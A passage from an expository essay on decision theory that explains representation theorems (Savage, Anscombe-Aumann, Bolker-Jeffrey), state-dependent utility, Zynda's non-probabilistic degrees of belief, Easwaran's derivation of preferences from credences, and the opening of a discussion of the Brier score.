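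Savage didn't need the coin to be fair, only partitions that are *almost uniform*, with n events such that no r of them together are more likely than any r + 1. Comparisons with such a partition confine a credence to an interval of width 3/n, which still shrinks to zero as n grows. P6 guarantees that suitable partitions exist. De Finetti had assumed that the agent can divide the states into any number of equally likely events. Savage thought P6 easier to accept, although it is logically stronger. If the agent would rather stake a prize on C than on B, she can surely find a coin and toss it so many times that adding any one sequence of outcomes to B wouldn't change her preference.

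Given these credences, each act amounts to a lottery with known probabilities. Savage could then obtain utilities from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved for such lotteries. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, any other outcome has utility p when it is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The result is a single set of credences, and utilities that are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. This uniqueness assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state; if utility can depend on the state, other credences can fit the same preferences.

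*A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* points out that Savage's defence of the laws of probability has an advantage over Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments. It does not assume that the plausibility of a statement is a real number, as Cox's theorem does, or assume something like expected utility, as Dutch book arguments do.

### Anscombe and Aumann

The statistician Frank Anscombe and the mathematician Robert Aumann found a simpler route in 1963 by giving the agent some probabilities to start with. She knows the chances on a roulette wheel but has to form her own opinion about a horse race. As HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains, an act specifies, for each horse, the roulette ticket she gets if that horse wins. Each ticket offers known chances of various prizes. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes these known chances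 as a yardstick for her subjective probabilities.

The best prize is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. A ticket pays the best prize if a horse called Comet wins and the worst if it loses. If an agent is indifferent between this ticket and a wheel that pays the best prize on 30 of its 100 equal slots and the worst on the rest, her credence that Comet will win is 0.3. *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, a set of notes on the 1963 paper, more compactly defines the credence as the utility of the ticket.

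The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and she must not be indifferent to everything. If each roulette ticket in one act is at least as good as the corresponding ticket in another, she must find the whole act at least as good. Under the main axiom, independence, if she prefers f to g, she also prefers a given chance of f to the same chance of g when she would otherwise get h in both cases.

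A simple example shows why credences measured in this way add up to 1. Suppose only two horses run, Comet and Star, and tickets on them have utilities c and d. If a fair coin tossed before the race decides which ticket she holds, the arrangement has utility (c + d)/2, by independence. If the coin is tossed after the race instead, she has an even chance of holding the winning ticket, whichever horse has won, and that chance has utility 1/2. Anscombe and Aumann assume that she doesn't care whether the toss comes before or after the race, so (c + d)/2 = 1/2, and c + d = 1.

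The representation is as unique as Savage's, and the proof works even for a race with two horses, whereas Savage's needs infinitely many states. But the agent has to accept the wheel's chances as her own credences and treat the race as another wheel. Someone who prefers known chances to unknown ones for their own sake violates the axioms.

### Bolker and Jeffrey

Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, doesn't separate acts, states and outcomes. All of them are propositions, and the agent has both a credence in each proposition and a desirability for it, which measures how much she would welcome its being true. An act is a proposition that she can make true. If p₁ to pₙ are the different ways in which p could be true, then:

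Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

Here P(pᵢ | p) is her credence in pᵢ given p. The weights can therefore differ from one act to another, so the theory can handle the student who is deciding whether to study. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.3 given that she doesn't. Passing has desirability 8 with studying and 10 without, and failing has 0 with studying and 2 without. Studying then has desirability 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. (Whether conditional credences are the right weights is a separate dispute, which led James Joyce to prove a causal version of the theorem.)

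Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. The theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and continuity, plus two special axioms. Under one of these, *averaging*, if p and q can't both be true, the desirability of "p or q" must lie between the desirabilities of p and q or equal one of them.

*Impartiality* concerns two incompatible propositions, p and q, that the agent finds equally desirable. Take a third proposition r, incompatible with both and more desirable. Between "p or r" and "q or r", she should prefer the one given which r is more likely. For example, suppose p and q have desirability 0 and r has desirability 1, and her credences are 0.2 in p, 0.3 in q and 0.2 in r. Then the desirability of "p or r" is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and that of "q or r" is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If she is indifferent between the two, she must consider p and q equally likely. Impartiality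 then requires her to remain indifferent whichever proposition replaces r. Jeffrey wrote in its defence, "The axiom is there because we need it".

Even so, the preferences usually fail to fix the credences. Suppose that one description of an agent gives her a credence of 0.5 that she will get a job, with desirability 1 if she gets it and −1 if she doesn't. To obtain another description, take each proposition in turn, multiply her credence in it by 1 + 0.2 × its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor:

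| | Credence | Desirability | New credence | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the job | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Doesn't get it | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 | −1.25 |

The new credences are still coherent. Each proposition's credence multiplied by its desirability is the same as before, so Jeffrey's equation still holds, and the order of the propositions by desirability hasn't changed. Both descriptions fit the same preferences, but in one she considers getting the job as likely as not, and in the other more likely than not. Offering her a bet on the job wouldn't show which description is correct, because the same change applies to propositions such as "I accept the bet".

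The change works only if the factor is positive for every proposition, so in this case none can have a desirability of −5 or lower. If her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, no change of this kind is possible and her credences are unique. Otherwise, the alternative credence functions must rank some propositions differently by likelihood. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, derive this from Villegas's result that two probability functions on an infinite domain like Bolker's must be identical if they rank all propositions alike.

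Joyce considers this the right result, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine what somebody believes. He shows how to restore uniqueness by adding conditions, separate from those on the agent's preferences, on which propositions she considers more likely than others. Bradley restores it by letting her have preferences over conditionals such as "if it rains, I win the prize", which resemble Ramsey's gambles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the lack of uniqueness may be a major reason why economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. They traditionally distrust talk of beliefs that goes beyond what preferences reveal. When the agent's preferences don't determine whether she thinks the job more likely than not, a constructivist holds that there is no fact about it, while a realist can say that there is.

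### The axioms as demands on real agents

All four theorems require complete preferences, but people often compare two options without either preferring one or being indifferent. Savage suggested testing for indifference by adding a tiny bonus to one option, which should decide the matter for someone who is indifferent. A student torn between medicine and music will probably still be torn if medicine comes with an extra £10. Savage considered allowing some options to be incomparable, but guessed that this would sacrifice much of the theory's power for little gain in realism.

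If an agent's preferences are incomplete, the method of equal events may only narrow her credence to a range. Suppose she prefers a prize on rain to the same prize on four of the eight possible sequences of three coin tosses, prefers the prize on seven sequences to the prize on rain, and has no settled preference between the prize on rain and the prize on five or six sequences. Her preferences then place her credence in rain between 0.5 and 0.875, and further tosses may not narrow the range much. Savage's theorem gets its extra precision by assuming that she always either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them.

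Even complete preferences are hard to observe. Savage imagines a man who is hot and would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If he chooses the swim from all three, nobody can offer him a choice between just the shower and the beer, because he already has the swim. The economist W. Allen Wallis suggested a solution to Savage. The man ranks all three options, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of them he ranked higher. His best choice is to rank them honestly, and the ranking reveals all his preferences among them at once. This works for a short list of real options, but Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible act.

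Many of those acts are impossible. P3 requires that an outcome be equally desirable in every state, so its description must include whatever affects its value. If lemonade is better on a hot day, "I drink lemonade" is too vague, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". Suppose there are two drinks, lemonade and cocoa, and two states, hot and cold. There are then four outcomes, and 4 × 4 = 16 ways of assigning one to each state. Only four of these acts are possible. The other 12 include drinking lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. The theorem requires the agent's preferences among all 16, and describing the outcomes more carefully only increases the proportion of impossible acts. This is especially awkward for Savage, who insisted that preferences should be determined by decisions between acts and not by introspection, because no decision could reveal a preference between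 two impossible acts.

The sure-thing principle has a similar problem, because it requires the states to be independent of the acts. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking can't use "I live past 80" as a state, and Savage would have to replace it with something like how her body is disposed to react to smoke. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, an observer must already know which states the agent believes to be independent of her acts to set up the problem correctly, and this is information about the beliefs he was hoping to measure. Jeffrey's theory avoids both problems, but in it an agent's preferences don't determine a unique set of credences.

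Finally, the theorems require a rich supply of things to compare. Ramsey's method requires midpoints, P6 requires events of arbitrarily small probability, and Bolker's theorem requires propositions that the agent can subdivide without end. An agent who distinguishes only ten states can't satisfy P6, but her simple view of the world isn't irrational. Adding a coin that she could toss as often as she liked would help, but her existing preferences don't determine how she would rank the new options, and different ways of extending those preferences may yield different credences. In *Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes thought it would be most unusual for any set of axioms strong enough to guarantee satisfactory measures to be clearly rational as well.

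### Measuring credences and justifying their laws

How damaging these objections are depends on what a theorem is for. Bradley distinguishes the problem of measuring credences from that of justifying the laws they are supposed to obey, and argues that Ramsey's theorem solves the first.

A method of measurement can rest on a theory that is only approximately true. Ramsey compared the theory behind his method to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful though it is known to be false. If someone deliberating calmly comes close to maximising expected utility, his method should give a reasonable estimate of her credences, even if a few axioms are too demanding for anyone to satisfy. He also described the degree of a belief as "a causal property of it", roughly how far the believer is prepared to act on it. Elliott suggests that a representation theorem can be read as describing this causal role.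 On that reading, the theorem is compatible with realism about credences and even helps the realist say what credences are.

It is harder to justify the claim that rational agents have coherent credences. The usual argument is that rational agents' preferences satisfy the axioms, and that preferences satisfying the axioms fit coherent credences. But an agent can violate the axioms that require richness without being irrational, which undermines the first premise. The conclusion also requires that she actually have the credences that fit her preferences, and no representation theorem proves this.

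A further problem with Ramsey's method is that his definition presupposes that the credence in not-P is 1 minus the credence in P (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Frank Ramsey*). Imagine an agent who has a credence of 0.6 in both, and who weights each payoff by her credence in the event that produces it. A gamble that gives her an outcome of utility 1 if P is true, and 0 if not, is worth 0.6 to her, so her measured credence in P is 0.6. If the outcomes are swapped, the gamble is still worth 0.6 to her, but Ramsey's formula now gives (0.6 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 0.4. Because her measured credence changes with the stakes, an observer using the method would conclude that she has no credence in P, rather than that her credences are incoherent. Since the method can find only coherent credences, it provides no independent evidence that credences are coherent.

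Savage relied more on the appeal of the axioms themselves. He thought they might serve as a crude theory of how people behave, but he mainly used them "to police my own decisions for consistency". When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction in his beliefs, and he never found it hard to reverse one of the three preferences. He admitted that he couldn't refute someone who felt no such discomfort and would rather follow her own taste.

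In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats an expected utility analysis as merely an argument that compares the decision at hand to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. Sometimes the comparison is convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better. This view fits the case of a doctor treating a sore throat, who can usefully ask whether she would rather bet on a bacterial infection or on a wheel with a 15% chance of winning. If she has no settled answer, asking may help her form a credence, but it doesn't measure one she already had.

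## When the same preferences fit different credences

Savage's theorem assigns an agent a single set of credences only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, her choices are compatible with almost any credences. Even if her utilities are fixed, she could have beliefs that break the laws of probability, combine them with her utilities by an unfamiliar rule, and still make the same choices as an expected utility maximiser.

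### Utilities that vary with the state

Imagine a farmer who doesn't know whether this year's harvest will be good or will fail. An observer offers her a range of bets and finds that she would as soon have £100 if the harvest is good as £100 if it fails. He concludes that her credence in a good harvest is 0.5. But perhaps she is 80% confident of a good harvest, and £100 would be worth four times as much to her after a failed one, when she would be struggling to pay her debts. Both descriptions fit:

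| | Good harvest | Failed harvest |
|---|---|---|
| First description: credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First description: utility of £100 | 1 | 1 |
| Second description: credence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second description: utility of £100 | 0.625 | 2.5 |

In the second description her utility is *state-dependent*, which means the same prize has different utilities in different states. The observer gets this description from the first by multiplying every utility by 0.625 if the harvest is good and by 2.5 if it fails. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5, each state contributes the same amount as before to the expected utility of any act, so no choice between acts can distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose £40 has a utility of 0.5 in the first description. An act that pays £100 after a good harvest and £40 after a failed one then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In the second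 description its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1.25, which is also 0.75.

The same trick works for any credences. Elliott gives the general formula in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. If credences p and a utility function u fit an agent's preferences, take any other coherent credences c that are above zero wherever p is, and let the utility of outcome x in state s be

v(x, s) = u(x) · p(s) / c(s)

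Then c(s) · v(x, s) = p(s) · u(x) in every state that matters, so c and v fit the same preferences as p and u. The new credences can even rank events in a different order. The farmer's bets fit a credence of 0.2 in a good harvest equally well if money is worth four times as much to her in good years. The observer therefore can't tell from her bets which harvest she thinks more likely.

Savage's axioms don't exclude this. P3 requires her to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the state, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change their order. P4 requires her to bet on the same event whatever the prize, and she does, because each state's multiplier applies equally to all prizes. Her preferences satisfy every axiom on both descriptions. The theorem proves that only one probability function fits them *when combined with a utility function that doesn't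 depend on the state*. The theorist chooses to represent her with such a utility function, and nothing in her preferences confirms that choice.

Savage might reply that "£100" is too vague and that the outcome is really "£100 after a failed harvest". But his theorem would then require her to have preferences over impossible acts, such as one that delivers this outcome in a year when the harvest is good.

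Her response to evidence doesn't show which description is right either. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a good harvest as before a failed one. By conditionalisation, her credence in a good harvest rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 in the first description and from 0.8 to about 0.89 in the second. In both, she now values a bet paying £100 on a good harvest exactly twice as much as one paying £100 on a failed harvest. So two very different sets of credences can both pass the test of carrying over from one decision to the next, even when new evidence arrives in between.

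The observer could change the prizes by offering bets that pay the farmer's cousin in another country, whose finances don't depend on the harvest. If the second description is correct, she should now strongly prefer the bet on a good harvest, although she is indifferent when the money is for herself. This would violate P4 and show that something is wrong with the first description. It wouldn't prove the second, since she might have a credence of 0.5 and care four times as much about her cousin in good years. That is far-fetched, but the observer knows this from his general knowledge of people, not from her preferences.

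### Zynda's alternative

With state-dependent utility, all the farmer's possible credences still obey the laws of probability. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that violate those laws.

In Elliott's version of Zynda's example, each credence p becomes a new degree of belief b = 9p + 1. An impossible proposition gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. The forager from the mushroom example, who had credences of 0.8 in paddy straw and 0.2 in death cap, now has degrees of belief of 8.2 and 2.8. These add up to 11, but her degree of belief that the mushroom is one or the other is 10, because she is certain of it. When A and B can't both be true, the degree of belief in "A or B" is the sum of the two degrees of belief minus 1.

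If she fed these numbers into the usual formula, she would sometimes choose differently. She therefore uses another rule. For each state, she multiplies the utility by her degree of belief and then subtracts the utility once:

V(a) = Σₛ [ b(s) · u(a, s) − u(a, s) ]

For the mushroom:

V(eat) = (8.2 × 1 − 1) + (2.8 × (−100) + 100) = −172.8

V(don't eat) = (8.2 × (−1) + 1) + (2.8 × (−1) + 1) = −9

These values are nine times the expected utilities, which are −19.2 and −1. Subtracting the utility removes the extra 1 in b and leaves 9 · p(s) · u(a, s), so the new rule ranks all acts in the same order as expected utility. An agent who follows it therefore satisfies all the axioms that an expected utility maximiser does.

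Zynda poses a dilemma for realists who want to defend the laws of probability with a representation theorem. If the forager's degrees of belief are real quantities, the theorem can't show that they are 0.8 and 0.2 rather than 8.2 and 2.8, so it can't show that they are coherent. The realist could avoid this by counting as real only what all the representations share. But then the forager's degrees of belief are purely qualitative. She thinks one thing is more likely than another, and the numbers are a convention. The dilemma doesn't arise for constructivists, who don't think that degrees of belief describe a state of mind. A realist who wants credences to be real, numerical and coherent needs a further argument that only the probabilistic description is true, and Zynda suggests that this argument might appeal to simplicity.

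Simplicity slightly favours expected utility, because its formula has one fewer step. But simplicity is weak evidence about psychology. A brain needn't use the method that is shortest on paper, and if it doesn't compute expected utilities at all, the formula's length has no bearing on what its states of belief are like.

### Whether the theorems define credence

In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can neither explain what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the claim that people ought to have coherent credences and maximise expected utility.

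In their main example, Sherlock Holmes starts out as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head then gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and he very much wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem takes only preferences as input, so it assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow. The objection that nobody could be in such a state assumes a connection between belief, desire and preference that the theorem doesn't provide.

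Anyone who wants to define credence by a theorem must therefore add that connection. If it is meant to describe actual people, their preferences must satisfy the axioms and the resulting numbers must describe their beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against this. Some people drive three miles for slightly cheaper petrol and spend more on the drive than they save. Many will cross town to save 10 dollars on 50 dollars' worth of groceries but not on a 2,295-dollar computer. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people reversed their preferences in ways that suggest they routinely break the axiom of transitivity.

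We can always reconcile such behaviour with the theory, for example by supposing that shoppers get special pleasure from a large percentage discount. But if utility includes every habit, impulse and bias that affects a choice, it is just whatever part of a preference belief doesn't explain. The claim that people maximise utility then can't be wrong and isn't informative.

The empirical claim has two more cautious versions. The first is that people approximately satisfy the axioms and have credences close to those in the fitted description. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as prospect theory, predict choices better. The second is that the theorem would correctly identify the credences of anyone who satisfied all the axioms. Nobody has met such a person, so nobody has evidence about what her mind would be like. She might use Zynda's rule,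 or her utilities might depend on the state.

Constructivists instead define "degree of belief" as the number that the theorem supplies. No experiment can refute a definition, but under this one probably nobody has degrees of belief, because probably nobody's preferences satisfy all the axioms.

These arguments are convincing against using a theorem as a definition. They are weaker against using it as a method of measurement, because, as Ramsey recognised, an approximately true theory may be good enough for that. Whether the errors are small enough is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a calm person choosing between small prizes and somebody shopping for a computer. The farmer is a harder case for measurement than Holmes or the shoppers, because the method can return the wrong credence even though she maximises expected utility perfectly.

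The argument that people ought to maximise expected utility has the same gap between the credences and utilities that fit an agent's preferences and those the agent actually has. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man called Jones, who pours a glass of fine whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. If his preferences as a whole fit those of a puritan who maximises expected utility, he satisfies all the axioms without maximising expected utility by his own credences and utilities. A defender could weaken the conclusion to say that people ought to act *as if* they maximised expected utility, but this adds nothing to the premise that their preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.

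Christensen tries to fill the gap with a norm that someone who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer a prize on B to the same prize on A. He argues that only one probability function can satisfy this norm for a given set of suitable preferences, so her degrees of belief ought to be given by that function. Meacham and Weisberg answer that many functions that aren't probabilities satisfy the norm too. One of them replaces each credence p below 1 with f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, and certainty with infinity. It turns credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into −0.75, 0 and 3. This keeps their order, which is all the norm requires, but the new numbers break every law of probability.

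Zynda could say that the two sets of numbers describe the same state of mind, since for him only the order is real. Meacham and Weisberg object that, on this view, an agent could regard A as more likely than B but not as *much* more likely, and one person could never be more confident than another. Yet people hardly need to think before betting on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on a politician's being an alien, and they take longer when two propositions seem about equally likely. A natural explanation is that their credences are further apart in the first case.

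The loss may be smaller than this suggests. A preference order that includes bets on enough coin tosses contains a good deal of information about how much more likely someone considers one event than another. If someone would rather bet on A than on any 900 of the 1,024 sequences of ten tosses, but would rather bet on any 100 of them than on B, she clearly regards A as much more likely than B. Two people who both consider the sequences equally likely can compare their confidence in the same way. But few people have preferences among such elaborate bets, so for most people the order alone would still fit many different credences.

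### When two descriptions say the same thing

One reply to Zynda is that 0.8 and 8.2 may be two ways of writing the same degree of belief, just as 10 degrees Celsius and 50 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Hájek rejects this reply on the ground that the laws of probability are fixed, and a function that isn't additive doesn't obey them.

Elliott thinks this reply works only if there is at most one correct way to put numbers on an agent's credences. The laws of probability apply to numbers, and a state of belief isn't a number. It is probably some pattern of connections in the brain, which people identify by how it responds to evidence and influences behaviour. The claim that rational credences are coherent should mean that a probability function *can* represent them accurately, even if some other function can too. Decision theorists already take this view of utility, where the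 choice of zero and unit is a convention.

Which descriptions are equivalent is then a substantial question, and Elliott answers it with a view he calls structural realism. He considers several ways to transform the credences of an expected utility maximiser while adjusting the rule of choice to compensate. The forager's credences show how three of them work:

| | Paddy straw | Death cap | Certainty | Combining incompatible events |
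|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | add |
| 10p | 8 | 2 | 10 | add |
| 9p + 1 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 10 | add, then subtract 1 |
| 10 to the power p | 6.31 | 1.58 | 10 | multiply |

With the numbers in the last row, she raises her degree of belief in each state to the power of the utility and multiplies the results. Eating the mushroom scores 10 to the power −19.2 and leaving it scores 10 to the power −1, so she still leaves it. Elliott counts all four rows, each with its own rule of choice, as the same psychology in different notation. Each row has an operation on its numbers that corresponds to addition for probabilities. Similarly, engineers can measure the same noise in watts per square metre, which they add, or in decibels, which they combine by a different rule.

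Elliott thinks two descriptions of an agent can predict the same choices without being equivalent. Consider an agent who has a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails, but is cautious about risk and gives each outcome a weight of only 0.5 when she evaluates a bet on it. Her choices can match those of someone who has a credence of 0.5 in each and no such caution. For Elliott, these are different states of mind, and the two descriptions of the farmer also describe different states of mind. A constructivist regards the descriptions in each pair as equivalent because the preferences are the same.

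Structural realism answers Zynda's own example well, because the realist no longer has to choose between coherent credences and real ones. But it also makes the farmer's case more pressing. If believing that a good harvest is 80% likely really differs from believing that it is 50% likely, and her choices don't reveal the difference, then something else must reveal it.

On the interpretivist view that David Lewis defended, an agent has whatever credences and utilities make the best overall sense of her, given her behaviour and evidence, on the presumption that she is more or less reasonable. Suppose the farmer's own records show that harvests in her valley have failed in two years out of ten. Suppose too that she is in debt, and that people in debt generally need money more after a bad year. The second description then makes much better sense of her than the first. The theorem alone gives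 no reason to prefer it, but an interpreter can also consider her evidence and circumstances.

This is close to how people ordinarily work out what others believe. Its weakness is that it presumes people are reasonable. Another farmer might keep the same records but, out of gloom, think failure as likely as not, while having no greater need of money in bad years. She would make the same bets, and an interpreter who knew only the records, the debts and the bets would probably assign her a credence of 0.8. If she lies awake worrying about the harvest, the interpreter has reason to reconsider. If nothing in her behaviour or feelings ever reveals the gloomy credence, an interpretivist is likely to say that she never had it, and here the interpretivist and the realist disagree completely. Likewise, on the interpretivist view, Holmes can't have Moriarty's beliefs unless they show up somewhere in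 what he says, fears or does.

### Evidence beyond ordinary bets

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue that the attempts to reduce degrees of belief to betting behaviour or to preferences all fail. They propose to treat degree of belief as a *primitive* concept, one that decision theory uses without defining it in other terms. Meacham and Weisberg favour a similarly modest approach, in which credence is a theoretical notion derived from the everyday idea of confidence, and finding out more about it is a job for psychologists.

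Taking credence as primitive easily makes sense of Holmes and the farmer. Beliefs are connected to perception, memory and emotion as well as to choice, and there is no obvious reason why the connection with choice should define them. That connection isn't even very reliable. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people know cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk.

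But people can't apply a primitive concept without some link to evidence. The primitivist can say that there is a fact about whether the farmer's credence is 0.5 or 0.8, but saying so doesn't give them a way to find out which it is. It is also unclear where the numbers come from. Everyday confidence comes in degrees, but the everyday idea doesn't require those degrees to run from 0 to 1.

The economist Elias Tsakas has proposed a more practical response to the farmer's problem. It brings in a *proxy*, a second uncertain matter in which the agent has no stake once the original state is settled. Consider a patient in a drug trial. An observer wants to know her credence that she will recover, but money may be worth much more to her if she does. A fair coin decided whether she got the drug or a placebo, and nobody has told her which. The drug has no side effects, so once she knows whether she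 has recovered, she won't care which pill she took. The pill can serve as the proxy, and the observer proceeds in three steps:

- He compares two bets that pay only if she recovers. One pays £10 if she recovers and had the drug, and the other pays £10 if she recovers and a wheel stops on red. However much £10 is worth to her when she is well, it is worth the same in both bets, so it cancels out. If she is indifferent when 60% of the wheel is red, her credence that she had the drug, given that she recovers, is 0.6.
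- He does the same with bets that pay only if she doesn't recover. Suppose she is indifferent when 20% of the wheel is red. Her credence that she had the drug, given that she doesn't recover, is 0.2.
- Her overall credence that she had the drug is 0.5, because she knows that a fair coin decided it.

Let p be her credence that she will recover. The laws of probability require that

0.6 · p + 0.2 · (1 − p) = 0.5

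and so p = 0.75. The observer never had to find out what money is worth to her in either state.

This method depends on knowing about the coin, because the observer couldn't get the 0.5 from an ordinary bet on her having had the drug. By her own credences, nine tenths of the chance of winning that bet comes from the case where she recovers, so its price would again depend on what money is worth to her if she recovers. The method also fails if she thinks the drug is useless, because her credence that she had it would then be 0.5 whether or not she recovers, and any value of p would satisfy the equation.

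A proxy doesn't remove the need for assumptions about utility. If the patient privately hopes that the drug works because her brother invented it, she has a stake in the proxy and the calculation may be wrong. The observer can't test the assumption that she has no such stake from her choices alone, just as he couldn't test Savage's assumption that way. But he can look for a proxy that makes the assumption plausible, whereas he can't change how the patient feels about getting better.

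### From credences to preferences

All the theorems derive credences from preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, instead assumes that the agent already has credences and utilities, and works out what she ought to prefer. This approach requires a separate argument that her credences should be coherent, for instance that incoherent credences are needlessly far from the truth. But it doesn't require the assumption that numbers fitted to her preferences describe her mind.

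An older argument also starts from credences. By the laws of large numbers, someone who always picks the act with the highest expected utility will very probably do better over a long enough series of independent choices than someone who doesn't. Easwaran gives two reasons why this isn't enough. First, a series of choices can be good overall and still contain some bad ones, so showing that the series is good doesn't show that each choice in it is good. Second, no finite series makes the better result certain, so one would still need a reason to prefer a very probable good result to a small chance of a spectacular one, and the principle of expected utility was supposed to provide that reason.

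His own argument extends a principle that almost nobody disputes by adding cases in which the agent ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then she ought to prefer A to C. The steps are easiest to see with a card drawn from a well-shuffled pack, where each act gives her a utility that depends on the card's suit.

1. *Dominance.* If one act gives a better outcome than another in every state, she ought to prefer it. So (8, 2, 2, 2) is better than (7, 1, 1, 1). Dominance can't compare (8, 2, 2, 2) with (1, 7, 1, 1), because the second act does better if the card is a heart.
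2. *Correspondence.* She ought to be indifferent between two acts if their states can be matched up one to one, with equal probabilities, so that matching states have the same outcome. Spades and hearts are equally likely, so (1, 7, 1, 1) is as good as (7, 1, 1, 1), and (8, 2, 2, 2) is therefore better than both. The rule also covers acts that depend on different things, such as a bet on a coin and a bet on whether a die shows an odd number.
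3. *Trade-offs.* She ought to be indifferent between two acts if the states in which the first is better are together as probable as those in which the second is better, and the size of the difference is the same throughout. So (8, 2, 2, 2) is as good as (6.5, 3.5, 2, 2), which loses 1.5 on spades and gains 1.5 on hearts.

She cannot compare (8, 2, 2, 2) with a certain utility of 3 using only the first two steps. The third lets her move another 1.5 from spades to diamonds and 1.5 more to clubs, which leaves (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5). This is better than (3, 3, 3, 3) by dominance, so she ought to prefer the original act, whose expected utility is 3.5.

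At every stage, Easwaran checks that the new indifferences don't contradict any strict preference from an earlier stage. He therefore derives the consistency and transitivity of preferences, which a representation theorem assumes. When credences and utilities are numerical, the three steps yield all the preferences of expected utility theory among acts with finite expected utilities. The argument involves a very large set of acts, most of which nobody could perform. But the agent needn't have any actual preferences about them, because the argument concerns only what she ought to prefer if she considered them.

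The obvious version of dominance is stronger than the one in step 1. It says that an act is better if it is never worse and is better in at least one state. This can conflict with correspondence only when there are infinitely many states, because with finitely many, repeating any one-to-one matching of the states with themselves eventually brings each state back to where it began. For example, suppose a wheel might stop at any point on its rim. One bet wins at a chosen point and at every point reached from it by repeatedly moving round the rim by a fixed angle, chosen so that the moves never return to the same place. A second bet wins at all of these points except the first. The stronger principle requires preferring the first bet, since it is never worse and is better at one point. But correspondence requires indifference, since turning the wheel by the fixed angle matches the winning points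 of the first bet exactly with those of the second.

Easwaran avoids the contradiction by requiring an act to be better in *every* state. This makes little difference to ordinary decisions. Under the stronger principle, (4, 3, 3, 3) is better than (3, 3, 3, 3). The same is true in his theory, because trade-offs turn the first act into (3.25, 3.25, 3.25, 3.25). The two principles differ on improvements that have zero probability of mattering, such as the extra point on the wheel. Even his version is compatible with correspondence only under certain conditions. It is enough that either no possible event has zero probability, or probabilities add up over infinite sequences of incompatible events and the ordering of outcomes meets a technical condition.

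One attraction of his approach also comes from infinite cases. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of utility if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third and so on. The expected utility is infinite. A second game that always pays one unit more also has infinite expected utility, so the usual formula can't rank the two, but the second is better by dominance. Standard representation theorems avoid this problem because their axioms rule out unlimited utilities, but they do so only because the theorems need a limit.

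The argument depends most on its third step. Someone who cares especially about the worst that could happen can accept dominance and correspondence, but she will reject the trade-offs. She would rather have 3.5 for certain than (8, 2, 2, 2), because the second act might leave her with only 2, and she may not see why an extra 4.5 on one suit should make up for 1.5 less on each of the other three. Easwaran accepts that a different third step might suit her better, and he doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view. His argument shows exactly where an expected utility maximiser and a more cautious agent disagree, but it doesn't prove that the cautious one is irrational.

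An observer also cannot use the argument to discover anyone's credences, since it takes them as given. But it does allow credences to explain what an agent ought to do, and it allows her to have those credences even when she fails to do it. Given his new credences and utilities after the blow to his head, Holmes ought to prefer the plan that endangers Irene Adler, and by that standard his preference for keeping her safe is a mistake. On a theory that derives his credences from his preferences, it would not be a mistake.

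## Accuracy and calibration

Easwaran's argument is about what an agent should prefer given her credences. A forager who is certain that every mushroom is a paddy straw could form her preferences that way and still die from eating a poisonous one. Credences worth acting on also have to fit the facts. *Accuracy* is how close they are to the truth in each case, and *calibration* is how well they agree with frequencies over many cases.

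### The Brier score

The most common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. A forecast of p scores (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The Brier score for a series of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

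Suppose an agent's credence in rain is p but she reports r. By her own credence, her expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

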